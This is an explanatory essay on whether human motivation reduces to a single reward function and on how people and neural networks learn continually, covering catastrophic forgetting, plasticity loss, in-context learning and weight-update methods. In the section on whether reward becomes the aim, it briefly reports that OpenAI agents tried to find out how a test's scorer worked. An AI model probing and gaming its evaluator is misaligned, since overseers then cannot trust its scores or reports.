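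*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further classes of goal that cause problems for Markovian rewards: goals with several objectives, goals that involve attitudes to risk, and goals that depend on what could happen as well as what does. An example of the third is wanting to be free to leave a job, even if one never leaves it.

### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually start a pebble-collecting company. If they are right, a simple reward in a rich enough world could produce knowledge, language and social skill. They also argue that a single number can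 represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising one number could produce learning and imitation, but they object that a weighted sum of goals can't represent every sensible trade-off between them. For example, a weighted sum of pay and time with her family may not capture how someone sensibly chooses among three jobs.

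| Job | Pay | Family time |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 10 | 0 |
| Part-time tutor | 0 | 10 |
| Teacher | 4 | 4 |

If pay has weight w and family time has weight 1 − w, the banker's job scores 10w, the tutor's 10(1 − w) and the teacher's 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so the banker's or the tutor's job always scores at least 5. The teacher's job therefore never scores highest, although plenty of people would choose it.

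Scoring each job by the smaller of its two numbers does pick the teacher's job, which gets 4 while the others get 0. This score is still one number, so the example counts only against weighted sums. But the smaller of two yearly totals is not a sum of daily rewards. To know whether an evening at work helps, she has to know how much pay and family time she has had so far, which is the two-room problem again.

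Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, in which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. These can't be written as a single number because they break continuity. It is less clear whether people have strict priorities. Parents say they would never trade a child's safety for money, but they accept the small risk of driving the child to the cinema.

The better argument for keeping objectives separate is that a person may learn faster that way, even if all her motives end up in one number when she chooses. Suppose a salty soup is worth 3 to an animal for its water and 5 for its salt. If the animal stores only the total, 8, it has to relearn the soup's value from experience when it stops needing salt. If it stores the 3 and the 5 separately, it can work out at once that the soup is now worth 3.

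### Do people choose consistently?

Amos Tversky tested transitivity in 1969 with five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble after that raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The chances appeared as shaded parts of a circle, which made those of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky screened 18 students, chose eight who seemed likely to be inconsistent, and had each compare every pair 20 times.

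Six of the eight students tended to prefer each gamble to the next one down the list, but the last to the first. Between neighbouring gambles, they usually chose the bigger prize, since the chances of winning looked about the same. Between the first and the last, they chose the better chance.

In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies. They argued that many of the results fit people whose preferences are transitive at every moment but change between moments. Suppose a woman is equally likely to be in any of three moods when somebody asks her:

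- A is best, then B, then C;
- B is best, then C, then A;
- C is best, then A, then B.

Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a circle, even though the preferences she holds at any one moment are never circular.

Changing moods can explain only some cyclic choices. No consistent ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each ranking can include at most two of the three. However much her moods vary, the woman's three percentages therefore can't add up to more than 200, which is exactly their total in the example above. If each percentage were 80, no mixture of consistent rankings could produce the total of 240. Regenwetter and colleagues found that most of the evidence for intransitive choice does not clearly exceed limits like this one.

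This is a better defence of people's rationality than of a single reward function. If the woman's ranking changes with her mood, the reward function has to include her mood as an input. A researcher who can't measure her mood independently has to infer it from her choices, and then the function can be made to fit any choice she makes.

Independence fares worse than transitivity. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the certain money. They also asked them to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% took the chance of 4,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, a preference for the certain money means that

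u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000),

so the same person should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. At least 45% of the participants must have made the inconsistent pair of choices, since 80 and 65 add up to 145. Maurice Allais had devised the original puzzle of this kind in 1953, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites it as a reason to think that independence excludes some goals that are sensitive to risk.

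Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from how people behave when they pursue it. A chess player who blunders, for example, still wants to win. This explains simple mistakes, but many people stand by these choices after someone explains the inconsistency to them. A person may also say that losing a gamble when she could have had 3,000 for certain would be worse than just winning nothing, because she would blame herself. If the outcomes include regret, her choices no longer violate independence. But a theorist who adds a new feeling whenever a choice looks inconsistent has again made a theory that fits anything. To avoid this, the theorist needs separate evidence of regret, such as people choosing the certain option more often when they will never find out how the gamble turned out.

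### The value of a drink

A glass of water is worth a lot to a thirsty person and nothing, or less than nothing, to someone who has just drunk a litre. This difference needn't be another inconsistency. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) showed how a single fixed function can produce it.

They assume that the body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. An animal's drive, D, is its distance from the set point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

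r = D(before) − D(after).

The same reward function can give a drink different values depending on the animal's water level. Suppose the set point for water is 100, a drink adds 10, and the reward is the reduction in distance from the set point. At a level of 80, the drink reduces the distance from 20 to 10, so the reward is +10. At 95, the drink raises the level to 105, which is equally far from the set point, so the reward is 0. At 100, the drink increases the distance from 0 to 10, so the reward is −10.

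With a curved measure of distance, the theory also predicts how needs interact. One version that Keramati and Gutkin's conditions allow is

D = √(w⁴ + f⁴),

where w and f are the distances from the set points for water and food. An animal that is 20 short of water and well fed gets a reward of 400 − 100 = 300 from the drink. If it is also 40 short of food, the reward falls to about 46. Severe hunger makes a drink less rewarding, even though the thirst is the same.

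Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its distance from the set points over time, if it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any route from a water level of 80 to the set point of 100 add up to 20. If the animal first lets its water fall to 20, it loses 60 and later gains 80, for the same total, even though it may nearly have died. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the recovery comes one step later, the detour is worth −60 + 0.9 × 80 = 12, which is less than the 20 for going straight to the set point.

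The theory can explain why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, animals got an injection of alcohol every day after a cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with Keramati and Gutkin's reward learned the same response.

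Homeostatic reinforcement theory comes much closer to a real reduction than a formula fitted to behaviour afterwards, because a researcher can measure an animal's salt or water level before offering it a drink. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt in this way. However, the theory only covers needs with a set point, and nobody has measured one for friendship or for a game like treading on the cracks in a pavement.

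### Does the brain put everything on one scale?

Even people who make coherent choices might not compute a value for each option. *Representations of Value in the Brain* notes that consistent choice mathematically requires a single scale of value, which led researchers to expect to find one in the brain. But the mathematics shows only that a scale fits the choices. The brain might produce them without using one, just as a ball rolls downhill without measuring its height.

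In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies and concluded that the brain has a common currency. They located it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead where activity rises with the value of very different rewards. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a common currency but reports that part of this region tracks the rate at which people exchange money for the sight of attractive faces. Value signals in this part of the brain also depend on need. In experiments described in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex responded to odours that predicted juice, but distinguished the odours less after the animal had drunk its fill of the juice.

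It is harder to show that these signals cause choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex linked its value signals to choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off one part of the region in rats did not change their choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of such experiments as conflicting and lists several other areas that represent value. The brain may well compute values without keeping them all in one place.

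*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the idea that people value different goods on a single scale, partly on the grounds that the alternative would be hard to manage. Someone who compared 100 goods pair by pair would need 4,950 separate trade-offs. With a single scale she would need 100 values, and if a food began to make her ill, she would have to change only one of them.

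Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain needn't store economic values. Some learning methods directly adjust the probability of each action instead. Someone who has learned to play rock, paper, scissors well picks each with probability one-third, and Hayden and Niv point out that this number is only a tendency to play rock, not the value of playing it. The reinforcement learning that developers use on language models works similarly, since it changes the probability of a response without having to store what the response is worth.

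Sripada answers that the learner still needed rewards on a common scale to decide how far to raise or lower each tendency. This is a good reply if the question is whether a common scale shapes behaviour. But Sripada thereby concedes a good deal about choice itself, because someone may choose by following tendencies that past rewards left behind, without consulting any value. For Hayden and Niv, motivation could then reduce to reward only as part of how a person learned, not as a quantity the person consults when choosing.

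Sripada also distinguishes having a common scale of value in the brain from meeting the coherence conditions. A shopper might prefer a £20 kettle to a £30 one until a £50 kettle appears on the shelf, and then prefer the £30 one. Her brain could still have computed a single value for each kettle, if that value depended on what else was for sale. Her choices would then fit no fixed ranking, even though they all came from a common currency. Sripada would count finding a measurable quantity in the brain on which very different options compete as success. He accepts that such a quantity may exist for only some kinds of choice.

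Other researchers think that people have several competing learners inside them. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated agent that had to keep several bodily levels near their set points by finding different resources. One kind learned from a single measure of overall success, while the other had a separate module for each need. The modular agents coped better when the world changed or the number of needs grew. They also explored without any added curiosity reward, because pursuing one need took the agent to places that the other modules had not yet learned about.

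These simulations support Vamplew and colleagues' point that learning can benefit from separate objectives. But the agents chose each action by adding up the modules' values, which requires a common scale. Their motivation therefore arguably reduced to one function when they acted, though not when they learned. The simulations show that such a design works well, but they don't show that the brain has it, and a person torn between cake and a diet might have either two modules or one system that can't decide.

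### Rewards from other people

Byrnes thinks people have an innate reward function that includes much more than food and pain. In his account, evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem compute it, while the cortex and some other regions learn from it during life. So two people with similar innate rewards can grow up to want very different things because they learned in different environments.

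Some of these rewards are social. Byrnes describes a sympathy reward, which makes it pleasant to think of a friend being happy and unpleasant to think of her suffering, and an approval reward, which makes it pleasant for people to think that somebody admires them. The approval reward could explain why a man tidies his flat before a guest comes, and perhaps also why he takes pride in a tidy flat when he expects nobody.

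The difficulty is explaining how genes could specify such a reward. They can't specify a circuit for "Maria thinks well of me", since nobody is born knowing Maria. Byrnes suggests that people evolved circuits that respond to simpler signs of other people, such as faces and voices, and that the brain learns which thoughts go with those responses. Eventually the thought of Maria's approval can trigger the reward even when she is absent.

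This would answer the objection that a reward function can cover only bodily needs, but it is still a sketch. Nobody has yet identified the circuits in enough detail to write the function down. Vamplew and colleagues point out that Byrnes's model of the brain contains three kinds of dopamine signal, for basic goals, for movements, and for correcting other predictions. Byrnes therefore reduces motivation to one main reward function in a system with several training signals.

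Byrnes would say that human motivation reduces to a reward function if researchers could write out the innate circuits and predict which experiences a person will learn to seek. Even then, they would not have a list of what that person wants as an adult. A stamp collector has no innate reward for stamps, so someone who knew all his innate circuits would also need to know how he came across his first album to predict that he would collect them.

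### Does reward become the aim?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a learner trained by reward doesn't necessarily want reward. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As it does so, the robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins. The reward strengthens the computations that produced the action, so the robot may end up with a tendency to tidy up rather than a wish to have the button pressed.

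In the update rule for language models, too, the reward affects how far the weights move, but the calculation doesn't require the network to represent the reward or pursue it. Similarly, praise may get a girl to practise the piano, and thirty years later she may play with no one listening because she loves the music.

A learner could still come to aim at reward. If it can predict which plans lead to high scores, and looking for such plans keeps earning reward, training will strengthen that search. The OpenAI agents that tried to find out how a test's scorer worked seem to have developed a similar aim. Turner's argument shows that learners do not automatically come to want reward, but it does not establish how often they do.

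Many people have learned to want things other than feeling good. Hardly any father would take a pill that made him perfectly content to neglect his daughter, even though he would feel as good afterwards as he does now. He wants his daughter to do well, and he judges the pill by that wish, not by how he would feel later.

A defender of the reward account can say that the father avoids the pill because the thought of taking it feels horrible. Byrnes would probably agree. But that feeling affects how the father thinks and chooses now, even though he has no plan to maximise reward over his life. A reward function in his brain can explain how he came to love his daughter without implying that he loves her in order to get reward.

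Abel and colleagues draw a related distinction for machines. In their example, Alice wants Bob to do something and designs a reward to get him to do it. The reward may define the task, or it may only leave a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps him learn. Either way, Alice knew what she wanted before she designed the reward. Evolution had no designer with a goal in mind, but one can still separate the result it selects for from the rewards it gave animals. Vamplew and colleagues observe that evolution selects for reproduction, while animals seek food, sex and company without needing any idea of reproduction.

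On Turner's view, even a complete description of a person's rewards would not describe her aims. We would also have to show how her experience turned those rewards into the particular things she now pursues.

### Writing down one goal at a time

A less ambitious approach is to write a separate reward for each goal a person adopts. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent a single-player game in a simulated bedroom full of toys, then translated 98 of the games into short computer programs. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. For example, a program might give a point each time the player throws a ball into the bin.

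The programs can use words such as "then" and "until", so a score can depend on the order of events. An interpreter tracks the player's progress and stores only the parts of the past that the game refers to. This is the same kind of fix as in the two-room example, but it needs less memory. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Parking in a space counts only the first time, so expressing his goal requires a record of the spaces he has used rather than a fixed reward for each space.

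People built many of their games from the same structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all the structures used in the programs. But 63 of the 126 different structures appeared only once, so a list of typical goals would have missed much of what people invented.

Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates games. It gives each possible game a single score, a weighted sum of 89 features such as how complicated the game is and how well its parts fit together. It learned the weights by comparing people's games with scrambled versions of them, then searched for new games with high scores. A hundred people rated a selection of games, and their ratings showed no significant difference between people's games and the model's when both were of a similar type. The model's games of types that nobody in the experiment had invented scored about a point lower on five-point scales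 for how fun they were to play and how easy they were to understand.

A single formula can generate new goals, at least for games set in one bedroom. It scores games by how closely they resemble ones people made, which may not be what people look for when they invent a game. Raters found the higher-scoring games more human-like and more fun, but less creative.

The experiment made goals easier to turn into programs than they usually are, because participants had to include a scoring system and the researchers left out unclear games. Davidson and colleagues admit that they don't know how to write a program for a goal such as "I want to do well in school". One could start with a pupil's average grade, but by June she may have decided that the year was good because she made two close friends, which she hadn't thought of in September. A program written in September would have to allow for that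 change of mind. Waiting until June would avoid this problem, but the program could then be written to fit any year she had.

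## How do people keep learning, and can a trained model do the same?

Between September and June, the pupil also learned some French and chemistry, and could still read and ride a bicycle afterwards. A neural network trained on French and then only on chemistry would probably forget much of its French, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

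Released language models avoid both problems because their weights are fixed, but people disagree about how much such a model can learn from its input and stored notes alone.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

The earlier network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ began with both weights at 1, and training it to output 0 for (1, 0) also cut its output for (1, 1) from 2 to 1. In general, when training corrects an error e on one input x′ with a step size a, the output for any other input x changes by

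a × e × (x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂).

The part in brackets measures how much the two inputs overlap. Here it is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which is also the overlap of (1, 0) with itself, so the old output falls by as much as the new one. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the overlap is 0, so training on one does not change the output for the other.

Overlap is also useful. A network that has learned about spaniels can make a good guess about setters only because the two share weights. Without overlap, it would have to learn about every breed from scratch. In a large network, the relevant overlap is between the weight changes that two tasks require, but the trade-off is the same.

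Mixing the tasks, which engineers call replay, solves the problem in this small case. Suppose the network alternates between the two tasks, each time making the smallest change to its weights that gets the current one right. After successive turns on the second task, its error on the first is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the weights approach 0 and 2, which solve both. Replay works well, but it requires keeping the old material or having a way to regenerate it.

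### A fast memory that trains a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain uses two memories that learn at different speeds. They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When the network trained on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but started to get facts about other animals wrong. It learned more slowly when the penguin was mixed in with the other examples, but it kept nearly everything it had already learned.

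In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records each event quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap very little. It later replays these events to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which slowly adjusts its connections. Because the replayed events are mixed with other experience, learning them doesn't overwrite older knowledge.

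The theory fits what happened to Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus to epilepsy surgery in 1953. He could still speak and remember much of his earlier life, but he formed hardly any new memories of facts or events. Animal studies also provide evidence of replay. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps.

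But the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues described rats that had spent weeks learning which flavour of food was buried at which place in an arena. The rats could then learn a new pair of flavour and place in a single trial, and two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it. McClelland later found that his original network behaved similarly. New facts that fit what it had already learned caused little interference, so it could learn them quickly.

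A language model can use a long prompt or a file of notes to store a new fact at once without disturbing old ones. Transformer therefore isn't quite right in reporting that language models can't learn continually because they have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus. Released models generally lack the next stage, in which the stored experience gradually retrains the weights.

### People interfere with themselves too

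Transformer also says that human brains "don't have this problem" of catastrophic forgetting, and that people forget gradually, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that new learning disrupts earlier memories much less in people than in neural networks. In 1959, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. By the end, people could recall only about half of the first set. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a neural network a similar task in 1989, it lost almost all of the first set after very little training on the second.

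The order of practice can have opposite effects on people and networks. Timo Flesch and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The trees varied in how leafy and how branchy they were, and people had to learn by trial and error that leafiness mattered in one garden and branchiness in the other. Some people practised on one garden for 200 trials before moving to the other, while others practised on both in random order. Everyone then took a test in which the gardens were mixed.

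People who had practised on one garden at a time did better than those who had mixed practice, even though the test was more like mixed practice. By contrast, a standard deep network learned both rules from mixed practice but lost the first rule when it practised on one garden at a time.

Concentrating on one garden seems to have helped people notice that only one feature mattered there and keep the two rules apart. The benefit was greatest for people who already tended to think of the trees in terms of leaves and branches. A network also forgot less when the researchers first trained it to represent the pictures well, without training it on the rules. So part of the human advantage may come from what people know before the task begins.

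Eleanor Holton and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement between people and machines. People and simple two-layer networks learned one rule for placing pictures on a circle, then another rule with new pictures, and then returned to the first set. When the second rule was similar to the first, both people and networks learned it faster, but afterwards they were more likely to apply it to the old pictures by mistake. A very different second rule was harder to learn but interfered less with the first.

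Some people, whom the researchers called lumpers, carried over a lot from the first rule and suffered more interference. Splitters kept the rules separate, which reduced interference but also meant they benefited less from what they had already learned. The researchers could produce either pattern in a network by changing how it started training, which affected how much its representations of the two tasks overlapped. People evidently face the same trade-off as in the two-weight example.

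These were short experiments with arbitrary rules, so we can't infer from them how a surgeon keeps her skills for thirty years, but they do show that people are susceptible to interference. A person who moves from Britain to France will probably reach for the gear lever with the wrong hand for a while, and may do it again when she comes home.

### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can make a network worse at learning new tasks, as well as making it forget old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, then kept training it on new pairs, one after another, for 2,000 pairs in all. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower its score. With one training setting, its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the last, about the same as a network with no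 hidden layers.

One cause is that parts of the network stop responding. In a common design, a unit outputs its total input if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If training changes its weights so that the total is negative for every picture, the unit always outputs 0. Gradient descent then has no effect on its incoming weights, so the unit keeps outputting 0. The researchers also found that weights grew large and that many units came to do the same thing.

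Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. At every step, it resets a tiny fraction of the units, choosing those with the lowest scores. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, so that it can learn something new, and outgoing weights of 0, so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the network. In a layer of 500 units, a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would reset one unit every 20 steps. Newly reset units are exempt for a while so that they have time to become useful.

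With these resets, the network kept learning new pairs well throughout the sequence. But continual backpropagation doesn't protect old skills, and a unit that contributes nothing to the current task may have been essential to an earlier one. The networks were also small compared with language models, so we can't assume that language models would show the same 12-point loss.

People also lose some plasticity. Infants become worse at telling foreign speech sounds apart, and adults who learn a new language usually keep an accent. But adults can still learn the language, and many other things, without having their neurons reset.

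### Can a frozen model copy a learner?

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a model trained to imitate a learner can't learn as that learner does once the model's weights stop changing. His example is a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games from the score by estimating the value of each possible move.

1. A deep Q-network starts with random weights and practises the game Breakout over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes, until it plays well.
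2. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, trains on the record of this practice to predict the learner's next move. Its weights then stay fixed.
3. The transformer now plays by itself. To remain a good imitation, it would have to keep improving over the next ten million moves, as a deep Q-network might, and find strategies that appear nowhere in the record.
4. A deep Q-network improves by changing its weights. The transformer would have to get the same result with its activations alone, which are the temporary numbers it computes from its input.

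Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching through every possible program, finding the deep Q-network's own learning algorithm, and running it. But training a transformer searches only among the functions that a transformer can compute. Byrnes thinks this search will find a good imitation of how the Q-network plays at a given stage, but not of the process that changes its play over millions of steps.

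He says the same about people. A model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, since many people who know that branch have written about it. But it can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a new field.

This is narrower than it may sound. Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they could never become superintelligent. He also doesn't rule out a model that keeps training its weights while in use. That would count as continual learning for him, but the update rule would be doing the learning, so it wouldn't be a case of imitation. (He separately doubts that a closed group of language models could put useful new concepts into their own weights this way.)

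### What activations can do

One reply is that in-context learning may already be a form of gradient descent. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer's layers can perform gradient descent on examples in the prompt. Byrnes accepts that this can happen for a small number of steps. At roughly one step per layer, a 100-layer transformer would perform about 100 steps each time it processed its input, while the deep Q-network took a million.

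A model can do more than this by writing things down. Each word it writes goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again, so a chain of reasoning has no fixed limit on its number of steps. Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. To understand eigenvectors, it would first need to understand matrices, and its weights would contain neither concept. It could write notes, but it would have to interpret them with the same weights that were inadequate for understanding the textbook. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her becomes easy in a few weeks.

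Defenders of in-context learning reply that a model might learn to write better notes than any textbook, with analogies suited to its own weights. The activations it stores while reading a good explanation could then serve much the same purpose as new weights. They add that a model may not need to learn much, because machine learning research already has its basic concepts, and a model that knows them could do a lot of useful work before it needed a new field of mathematics.

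Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest real case may be Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its prompt, translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, with no change to its weights. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in this kind of test came from the translated sentences and very little from the book's explanations of grammar. Learning a new language also requires fewer new concepts than learning linear algebra, since the model has already learned concepts such as verbs.

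Byrnes makes a similar argument about stored notes. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. This is a good argument against the idea that a database could replace an education, but it is weaker when the notes are about things the reader mostly understands. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent with fixed weights that kept notes on its attempts at simple science tasks in a simulated world. Notes from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points, and adding to them with practice raised its score by another 7.

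Algorithm distillation is the most direct challenge to Byrnes, because it is an attempt to do what he says is impossible. Michael Laskin and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on the complete learning histories of many reinforcement-learning agents. The transformer then improved at tasks it hadn't seen without any change to its weights, using only the record of its attempts so far.

Byrnes thinks the tasks were too simple and too similar to show this. In one, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a room of 81 squares. Once it found the goal, it only had to remember which square it was in, which takes about 6.3 bits (log₂ 81). A transformer could learn from the histories to search the room and then return to wherever it got a reward, without learning how to acquire a new skill.

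He proposes a better test, which is to train the transformer on a record of the teacher's history that stops well before the teacher has mastered a game, then see whether the transformer goes on to play better than anything in the record, as a real reinforcement learner would. In the debate over his argument, one critic cited a graph from a later paper in which the imitator seemed to do this. But the critic conceded that he had misread the graph, because the imitator had probably trained on more of the teacher's history than it showed.

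Byrnes's argument is convincing for the deep Q-network because the gap between a hundred steps and ten million is so large. How far it applies to office work depends on how much of that work requires concepts the model lacks, which his argument can't establish.

### Six months in a prompt

Many developers are betting that continual learning will require few weight updates. New employees often take about six months to become useful, and a model might be able to keep six months of experience in its input. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long inputs and good memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It notes that attempts to update weights during use usually cause catastrophic forgetting, or change the model very little because there is so little useful data.

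Six months of conversation and reading would nearly fit already. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee who works eight hours a day for 125 days takes in

2,000 × 8 × 125 = 2 million words,

or about 2.6 million tokens. Some models accept one or two million. But the employee also sees screens and meetings, and a model's own reasoning takes up space too, so the true figure would be several times higher.

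In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that longer inputs won't be enough. Amodei had told him that models may do worse on long inputs if they were trained on shorter ones. Patel asks why skill should carry over from office exercises to building a company if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones.

Patel also thinks that keeping a model's weights fixed wastes the best data. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading developer's computing goes into running models for users. These models are used in real organisations and make mistakes that matter, but none of this experience improves their weights. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who does endless case studies but never gets to do an internship.

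Patel's remaining objection is about storage. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to reprocess its whole input for every new word. At about 0.33 megabytes per token, Llama 3.1 70B would need about 850 gigabytes for 2.6 million tokens, six times as much as its weights take up. Newer designs shrink the cache considerably, but it still grows with experience, whereas a person's head doesn't. Patel suggests that having to compress what we learn helps us to generalise from it.

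In an example from the Dwarkesh Podcast, a student who has never played the saxophone tries it, fails, and writes notes about what went wrong. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries. Nobody would expect this to produce a good saxophonist. As a comparison with a language model learning from notes, the example slightly understates what the model can do. A model is seldom a complete beginner at a written task, and notes such as "this client wants prices without tax" may be enough. The comparison fits better where skill depends on practice that is hard to put into words.

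### Moving lessons into the weights

The alternative is to let experience change the weights without damaging what they already hold. IBM describes three established approaches: replay, adding new capacity, and regularisation, which limits changes to important weights. The best-known example of regularisation is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task,

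new loss + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This method's penalty protects each weight separately, so it can't represent the fact that one weight may fall if the other rises. The two-weight network shows the problem. Both weights mattered equally to the first task, so we can set both values of F to 1, and λ to 1 as well. Training on the second task now minimises w₁² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², which gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The network outputs 1.5 on the first task instead of 2, and 0.5 on the second instead of 0. It solves neither task, although weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both.

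The usual way to add capacity to a language model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it using the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which have 65,536 numbers in total. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

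Training even a small adapter takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) instead trains a second network, a hypernetwork, that reads a document and produces the adapter in one pass:

adapted weights = original weights + H(document).

The hypernetwork H trains on a wide range of documents and questions until it can handle new ones. The model can then answer questions about a document that is no longer in its input.

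*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The model always saw the correct preceding text in this test, which makes recall look better than it would be in practice. If errors were independent, its chance of getting 20 tokens in a row right would be 0.849²⁰, or about 4%. *Internalizer* presents the result as a basis for further work and hasn't yet tested whether the adapters help with real tasks. Byrnes doesn't count such methods as real continual learning, because storing a document is different from building up new concepts over years.

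Another approach is to change very few weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one token. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. All three methods learned the new facts equally well, but scores on a set of older general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse updates. LoRA still caused so much forgetting because its added weights affect every answer.

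How a model gets its training examples also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared fine-tuning on demonstrations with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Both could reach the same skill on a new task, but reinforcement learning did less damage to old skills. Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those it would have given before training, measured by KL divergence.

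Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the other 0.6 on wrong answers. Ideally, rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats. Imitating a demonstrator who always gives the less likely correct answer changes the model more, with a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, even though her answer is also correct.

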